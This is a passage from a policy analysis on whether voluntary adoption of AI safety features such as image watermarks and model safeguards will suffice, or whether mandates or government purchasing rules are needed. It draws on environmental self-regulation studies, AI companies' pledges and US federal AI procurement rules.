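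Hosted features can disappear just as quickly. A fleet never loses its airbags in an afternoon, but a host can change a default or a customer can switch to another model. S-curves only go up, and adding several together doesn't help. Alpay and Alpay's main model does allow a dip:

A(t) = N₀ × e^(−αt) + U × (1 − e^(−βt))

A is total use, N₀ is the initial use that comes from novelty and fades at rate α, and U is the lasting use that builds up at rate β. If the novelty wears off faster than lasting use grows, adoption falls before it recovers. A labelling effort that began under bad publicity could follow the same path once the publicity faded. This is only an analogy, however, and the model's main test used synthetic data.

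Downloaded models persist because their suppliers can't update other people's copies. From 2027, California's AB 853 will bar hosting sites from distributing AI systems that break the disclosure rules, according to AGORA's summary. This will affect new downloads but not existing copies.

Overall safeguard coverage depends on how use is split between hosted and downloaded models. Suppose 80% of use is on hosted models, where 95% of use has a working safeguard, and 20% is on downloaded models, where 10% does. Overall coverage is 78%. If the hosted share falls to 60%, coverage drops to 61%, even if no supplier removes a safeguard. Shifts like Airbnb's and DoorDash's use of downloaded Chinese models could cause this kind of drop.

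Published files are the most persistent because nobody goes back to mark them. Suppose 60% of new AI images carry a working mark and four years' worth of unmarked images already exist. If output is constant, 26% of all AI images will be marked after three years. If output doubles every year throughout, the figure is 53%, because new files outnumber the old ones. The number of old unmarked files is the same in both cases, so anyone looking for a fake without a mark can still find plenty.

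Provenance features in cameras will probably spread more like safety features in cars. According to a California State Assembly analysis, devices first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028 must embed provenance data by default. Older cameras will keep taking unsigned pictures until their owners replace them.

### Counting by harm

Ordinary coverage counts a birthday card and a fake video of a bank run equally. Risk-weighted coverage counts each use by the harm it would be expected to cause without the feature:

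R = Σⱼ hⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ hⱼ

Here hⱼ is the expected harm from use j, which depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how many people it would affect. The term cⱼ is 1 if the feature is present and working, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose AI tools produce 1,000 images and 900 of them are marked. Twenty images are harmful, all equally so, and ten of those are unmarked. Coverage is 90%, but risk-weighted coverage is 50%, because an unmarked image is nine times as likely to be harmful as a marked one.

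| Change | Coverage | Risk-weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 50% |
| Mark another 50 images, chosen at random from the unmarked ones | 95% | 75% |
| Mark another 50 images, all harmless | 95% | 50% |
| Five harmful images move to tools that don't mark | 89.5% | 25% |

Voluntary adoption may well look like the third row, because companies with respectable customers have the least to lose by marking. The last row is a risk if marking works, because that gives people who want to deceive a reason to use other tools. Coverage would barely change, so a forecaster who tracked only coverage would miss the loss of half the protection. The carmakers' AEB pledge had the same weakness, because General Motors could meet it without equipping most of its heavier, more dangerous vehicles.

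Harm also depends on reach, which a platform can change without adding labels. On 2 December 2026, Instagram announced that it would stop recommending posts by users who don't label realistic AI-made images and videos, as Hutchinson reported. Suppose 100 AI-made posts get equal views and 60 have labels. If Instagram detects 20 of the other 40 and cuts those posts' views by 80%, the labelled share of views rises from 60% to 71%. Instagram admits that its systems will sometimes be wrong and lets creators ask for a review, so some people who never used AI could lose viewers.

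The main weakness of this measure is its weights, because nobody has good estimates of the expected harm from different AI images, let alone from chatbots with and without safeguards. A few rare but terrible uses could also account for most of the total harm. A forecaster can at least publish the result under several sets of weights. In the example, if each harmful image from the unmarked tools did three times as much damage as one from the marked tools, risk-weighted coverage at the start would be 25% instead of 50%.

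## When a mandate or a purchasing rule becomes necessary

A government with a good forecast of voluntary coverage still has to decide whether that coverage is enough. The decision depends on how much a law would add, what it would cost, and why companies adopt the feature, since some may be doing it only to avoid a law. Economists have studied that motive mostly in agreements to cut pollution.

### How the threat of a law supports an agreement

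In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), Segerson and Miceli modelled a bargain between a regulator and a polluter who both know that the legislature may act if they don't agree. Their earlier working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), covers both a single firm and industries with several firms.

A simplified version shows how the bargain works. Suppose a law would make a company cut its pollution by L tonnes, the legislature would pass it with probability p, and the cost of a cut rises with its square. The company will accept a voluntary cut of a tonnes if that costs no more than the law would on average:

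v × a² ≤ p × c × L²

Here v sets the cost of voluntary cuts and c the cost of cuts under the law. The largest cut the company will accept is:

a = L × √(p × c / v)

Voluntary cuts may be cheaper because the company can choose its own methods. The table gives the results for a law requiring a cut of 100 tonnes.

| Chance of a law | Average cut if they don't agree | Largest voluntary cut, same cost | Largest voluntary cut, 20% cheaper |
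|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 32 | 35 |
| 25% | 25 | 50 | 56 |
| 50% | 50 | 71 | 79 |
| 80% | 80 | 89 | 100 |

With a 25% chance of a law, the regulator can expect an average cut of 25 tonnes from the legislature, and the company would agree to cut up to 50 to avoid the risk. Any deal between those two figures suits both sides, which is why Segerson and Miceli found that a mutually beneficial agreement always exists when there is only one company. How much the agreement achieves depends on the threat of a law. A strong enough threat can produce the ideal cut but doesn't guarantee it, and with no threat the company in this example does nothing.

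An agreement is harder to reach when it involves several companies, because each would like the others to do the work. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some companies will still take part. For example, ten companies might each face a $15 million tax unless the industry meets a target that costs $56 million in total to meet. If four companies share the cost, each pays $14 million and saves $1 million, while the other six pay nothing. None of the four can gain by leaving, because the remaining three would each have to pay almost $19 million and would prefer the tax.

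The carmakers' braking pledge avoided this problem because companies covering almost the whole market signed it. The market for image generators is closer to the example, since most large companies mark their pictures but most of the small apps in the 2025 survey did not.

Economists disagree about how much to expect from such agreements. In Glachant's (2003) model, the chance of a law depends on a lobbying contest between environmentalists and polluters. The model predicts that an agreement that improves welfare will always emerge, and that it will be more efficient than the quota the legislature might have imposed. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) is less optimistic. It argues that programmes offering companies only modest help and good publicity may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made a tax impossible.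 The two views are compatible because companies face a real threat of legislation in Glachant's model but may not in the programmes Lyon describes.

### Adopting a feature before the law arrives

Anticipatory compliance makes it harder to measure a law's effect. If companies adopt a feature because they expect a law, a forecaster who compares coverage before and after the law takes effect will credit too much of the adoption to voluntary action. It would be better to compare against the coverage there would have been if nobody had expected a law, but no one can observe that directly.

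Differences between regions give some clues, such as OpenAI's decision to turn on its text watermark by default only in the EU.

Early adoption can also weaken the threat of regulation that prompted it. In 2017, NHTSA cited the braking pledge when it declined to start writing a rule. That was reasonable if the pledge was going to work, but companies can exploit the same reasoning by doing just enough to make a law look unnecessary.

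If a legislature abandons a planned law, voluntary coverage may fall further for hosted AI models than for cars, because AI companies can remove a feature much more easily than carmakers can.

### A chemical industry programme without penalties

The best-known test of self-regulation without sanctions concerns Responsible Care, a programme the US Chemical Manufacturers Association started in 1989. Several accidents had badly damaged the industry's reputation, above all the one at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

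Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care. The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets, so a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a factory or by using less office paper. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed themselves, nobody outside checked the results, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

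King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the programme with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using pollution reports that factories had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency. The sample covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies. Of those companies, 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and compared each facility's emissions with that estimate.

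Members tended to be large, well-known companies, and they polluted more than similar companies outside the programme. In the main analysis, they also improved more slowly than non-members. Because the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, the association could truthfully have reported great progress even though its programme produced no measurable improvement.

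The evidence that Responsible Care did harm is weaker. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That analysis could detect an effect only from the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The evidence suggests that the programme failed to speed up its members' improvement, but it is unclear whether it slowed them down.

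The programme might even have helped non-members, which began improving faster after 1990 while members continued at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the companies that had not joined.

King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's safety body, which another scholar had judged highly successful. It dealt with fewer companies, which competed less with one another, and it could pass its findings to the federal nuclear regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator shut down a plant. They concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can discover poor performance and punish it.

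The chemical industry later moved in that direction. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that the association had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists similar conditions for success: an outside threat, impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules.

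These conditions matter because voluntary programmes became very common. Mazurek's *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms* counted 42 at the US federal level since 1988. The number of programmes and participants is no better evidence of success than TikTok's count of labels.

### When the customer asks for a certificate

A large customer can act as the informed outsider. In 1999, Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to get their factories certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, within three or four years. An independent auditor has to approve the certificate, so the requirement provided the outside check that Responsible Care lacked. Suppliers that refused could also lose business.

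ISO 14001 covers how a company manages its environmental effects and doesn't limit emissions. A factory that pollutes heavily can be certified if it has the required policies, targets and audits. Nearly all suppliers could therefore be certified without the certificates showing how much less they pollute. Similarly, the Energy Star logo on an office computer showed that it had a sleep mode, but not whether the computer used it.

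The pressure also varies between suppliers. A company that sells most of its parts to Ford has little choice but to comply, while one that sells Ford a few standard bolts could stop supplying it. An AI developer that sells mostly to consumers could likewise turn down a government department that sets conditions for the chatbots it buys.

### Whether AI companies kept their pledges

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, on matters such as testing models, sharing information and marking AI-made media. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each company using its public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed 76% of the time,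 and the whole team settled the disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Group or commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies | 53% |
| Seven companies that signed first | 69% |
| Eight companies that signed second | 45% |
| Watermarks and provenance, all companies | 92% |
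| Watermarks and provenance, eight companies with audio or image models | 84% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 17% |

These figures measure the evidence companies published, not the share of promises they kept. A company scored zero if it published no evidence, even if it was doing the work in private, and there are good reasons not to publish every detail of how it protects model weights (the parameters a thief would need to copy a model). But for each question about weight security, at least one company could answer publicly, so the need for secrecy doesn't fully excuse the eleven companies that scored zero on all of them.

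Other scores were too high. Companies without audio or image models got full credit for watermarking because they had nothing to watermark. Even the 84% shows mainly that companies had marking tools and took part in standards work, not that the marks reached viewers.

The early signatories scored best, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these companies' practices already matched the pledge. Responsible Care had almost the opposite pattern, with worse polluters more likely to join. In either case, a simple comparison of companies can't show what joining changed.

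At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks from their models. Eight of them had not done so by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria. The scores were low, and many commitments were too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

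Companies can also change what they promised. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares versions of AI companies' safety frameworks to find undisclosed changes. For example, Anthropic removed a commitment about deleting model weights. It announced that it was dropping hard unilateral commitments in general, but didn't mention this one. Anthropic explained that it wanted commitments that were difficult but achievable in the current environment. That may be a sensible reason to revise a commitment, but a forecast based on the old one would have been wrong.

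*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies as failing on accountability because the companies define safety, judge their own performance and revise the terms. This criticism concerns the design of the commitments, and companies could still behave well under them. The braking pledge also relied on self-reporting, but it had a numerical target, a deadline and a yearly table that made failure easy to see. A pledge to attach content credentials to 95% of exported images by a certain month would be far easier to assess than most of AI companies' promises.

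### A rule for deciding

A mandate is worth having if the harm it prevents is greater than its costs. Let V(t) be coverage in year t without the law and M(t) coverage with it. Then the net gain is:

G = Σ H × (M(t) − V(t)) − K − q × W

The sum runs from the first year the law can take effect to the end of the period that matters. H is the harm that full coverage would prevent each year, K is the extra cost of compliance, q is the chance that the law sets the wrong standard, and W is the cost of correcting that standard. If some uses are much more dangerous than others, M and V should be coverage weighted by risk.

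Suppose full coverage would prevent $100 million of harm a year. A law passed now takes effect in year 4 and immediately raises coverage to 95%, and we evaluate it over the following ten years. Compliance costs 20 cents for each dollar of harm avoided. The standard has a 25% chance of being wrong, and fixing it would cost $200 million. The table compares three logistic curves for voluntary coverage.

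| Voluntary coverage | Year 4 | Year 14 | Harm avoided by law | Compliance cost | Expected cost of wrong standard | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 84% | 95% | $12m | $2m | $50m | −$40m |
| Slow | 8% | 79% | $547m | $109m | $50m | $388m |
| Stops at 60% | 53% | 60% | $358m | $72m | $50m | $236m |

The law loses money in the fast case because companies adopt the feature almost fully before the law becomes binding. If it doesn't become binding until year 8, about the interval Congress and NHTSA allowed for automatic braking, its net gain falls from $388 million to about $138 million in the slow case, and from $236 million to about $118 million in the case that stops at 60%. The delay reduces the gain more in the slow case because companies keep adopting the feature in the meantime. When coverage has stopped at 60%, the gap stays at 35 percentage points unless something else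 changes, so a late law is still useful.

An immediate jump to 95% is realistic for hosted AI models, but not for cars.

The numbers are invented, and H is the hardest to estimate for AI. Nobody knows how much harm a watermark on every AI-made picture would prevent. The rule is still useful because it shows which disagreements matter. For example, two people who agree about the harm may disagree about whether a law is needed because one expects voluntary coverage to reach 95% and the other expects it to stop at 60%.

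### The case for waiting

Early data often can't show which of those two people is right, which is a good reason to wait. Suppose a government knows that voluntary coverage is following either the fast curve or the one that stops at 60%. Waiting two years will show which, but any law will then become binding in year 6 instead of year 4.

Waiting saves the $40 million cost of an unnecessary law in the fast case but loses about $61 million of net benefit in the other case, so waiting is better if the chance of the fast case is above about 60%. If two more years of experience would also reduce the chance of a wrong standard from 25% to 5%, that threshold falls to about 34%.

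Mandating a standard for new technology carries a considerable risk of choosing the wrong one. A 2024 rule on text watermarks could have forced companies to use a method that barely works on computer code and can lead to false accusations. NHTSA has already proposed delaying its braking rule. The Energy Star programme could tighten its voluntary requirements several times, while changing a law usually takes longer and gives opponents another chance to block it.

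Voluntary action can also be faster, as the braking pledge probably was. If companies are still trying different solutions to a problem, a law that requires one of them can stop companies from developing the others.

These arguments are weaker if the government does not intend to act later. In Segerson and Miceli's model, companies do more when they expect a law, so promising not to regulate them would reduce the voluntary adoption that the government is waiting to see. A better approach is to announce a test in advance, for example that a rule will follow unless independent audits find working marks on 80% of new AI-made images by a certain date. The government then gets its two years of evidence while keeping the threat of a rule, provided that companies believe the threat.

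### Signs that voluntary adoption will fall short

The most obvious sign that a mandate or purchasing rule is needed is that adoption slows well below the target, especially if the remaining suppliers have announced no plans to add the feature. DNSSEC signatures on .com names are an example. But adoption that levels off early isn't always a problem. A law requiring curve-adaptive headlights might have wasted money, since other headlights can do the job.

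Who is missing matters more, as it did with General Motors' heavier vehicles. If image tools that add no mark produce most of the harmful fakes, another large company joining the voluntary system won't help much.

Some companies will never have a business reason to adopt a feature because they would pay for it and other people would benefit. Many small image apps are in this position. A law isn't always necessary in such cases. The Dutch domain registry overcame a similar problem by paying registrars a few cents per name. Payment is less promising for image apps, because a developer whose customers want unmarked pictures might need far more than a few cents.

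A law also needs a requirement that someone can test. An inspector can check whether an exported image has valid content credentials, but it is much harder to test whether a chatbot is "safe" or whether a label stopped anyone from being fooled. If lawmakers require a list of procedures instead of the result they want, companies may follow them without achieving that result, as they could under Responsible Care.

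By these criteria, the case for legally requiring marks on AI images is fairly strong. Small providers had low coverage in 2025 and little reason to improve, and the marks can be tested. The case is weaker for text, where detectors often miss marked passages. Nobody has measured the coverage of safeguards built into models well enough to forecast it, so a requirement to publish coverage data makes more sense as a first step than a requirement to reach a particular level.

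### Laws, purchases and gatekeepers

Even where voluntary adoption falls short, a purchasing rule or a gatekeeper's requirement can sometimes do the work of a mandate.

| | Mandate | Purchasing rule | Gatekeeper's requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Two years from the EU AI Act to its marking rules; almost eight for US automatic braking | 180 days for Energy Star computers in 1993; about seven months from first draft for a US AI clause | 102 days for Chrome's change to trusted certificates |
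| Reach | Everyone who sells in the jurisdiction | The buyer's own purchases, and other customers if one version is cheaper | Everyone who needs access to the gatekeeper's users |
| Enforcement | Fines and recalls, after possible court challenges | Loss of the contract | Warnings or refusal, with little right of appeal |

Only a mandate can reach a company that has no government customers and doesn't need a gatekeeper. Even a mandate may not reach someone who runs a downloaded image model on a private computer.

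Purchasing rules work best for features that suppliers can add cheaply to every copy, such as sleep mode. They work less well for a special reporting service for federal agencies, because a company can provide it without changing anything for its other customers.

App stores could be the most effective gatekeepers for AI image apps. Apple and Google could refuse image generators that don't mark their output, which would reach many small providers faster than taking each one to court. But the two companies might not want to lose the apps' business, and developers would have no vote on the rule. Websites that offer the same service in a browser could ignore it.

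### AI purchasing rules in late 2026

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues memoranda that tell US federal agencies how to buy AI, and agencies then put terms into their contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has written its own clause for language models.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
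| OMB memo M-25-21 | Issued in 2025 | Agencies' own use of high-impact AI |
| OMB memo M-25-22 | Issued in April 2025 | How agencies buy AI |
| OMB memo M-26-04 | Agency policies due by March 2026; expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it | Bias in language models |
| GSA clause 552.239-7001 | In effect since 19 October 2026; formal rulemaking still to come | Government data in language models, and notice of weaker safeguards |

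M-25-21 requires agencies that use AI for high-impact purposes to provide human oversight, offer people a way to appeal, and stop using any system that doesn't meet the minimum requirements, according to the National Law Review. Agencies can grant waivers but must report them publicly. M-25-22 adds risk management, a preference for American AI, and protections against lock-in to one supplier's technology, according to OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026).

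OMB's memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), has less to do with safety. It told agencies to require compliance with its principles in contracts for language models, and to give users a way to report answers that violate them. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, the memo mainly requires sellers to provide information about how they built and changed the model. The memo doesn't ban any model, and it exempts national security systems and models that agencies get under free, open-source licences.

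*White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies also needed time to apply the memo. The Energy Department issued its instructions to contracting staff, *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), on 8 May, two months after OMB's deadline for new policies.

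GSA's clause comes closer to requiring safeguards. A contractor must tell the government within seven days about any material change that significantly weakens a model's guardrails, increases its bias or makes its answers less truthful. The government also has both of the informed outsider's powers, to check and to punish, because it can run its own automated tests for safety and other qualities and can suspend use of the model at any time (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

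But the duty to report a weakened safeguard doesn't set a minimum level of protection, so a model that started with poor protections could stay that way without triggering a notice. The clause is also about language models, so it does little for watermarks on pictures. And the notice goes to the government, so other customers of the same model may never hear about the change.

The clause became narrower as GSA revised it. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), covered AI in general. The June draft focused on language models but would have applied to their entire supply chain, including developers with no direct link to the main contract, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of it, including the possible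 exclusion of open-source AI, as reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

The final version passes obligations only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued that duties should follow the data instead of the model's author. That is sensible for privacy but suits safeguards less well. If a contractor downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the developer never handles the data. The clause then makes the contractor responsible for the model and places no duty on the developer, which trained the model's refusals.

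The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that the clause overrides conflicting commercial terms and requires contractors to report material violations within 72 hours. GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of contracts on 6 November. The clause applies only when the government is buying AI, so a contractor that uses a chatbot to write internal emails is normally exempt. No federal acquisition rule covers agencies that use AI to evaluate bids either, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

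States can set conditions on their own purchases too. In September 2023, California's governor ordered guidelines for buying generative AI, and the state published them in March 2024. A state buys less than the federal government, so its effect on what other customers get depends even more on whether suppliers prefer to sell one version everywhere.

The federal rules may not last long enough to have that effect. GSA can withdraw its clause without a vote in Congress. A supplier that can meet the terms with a temporary arrangement for federal customers has little reason to redesign the product everyone else uses.
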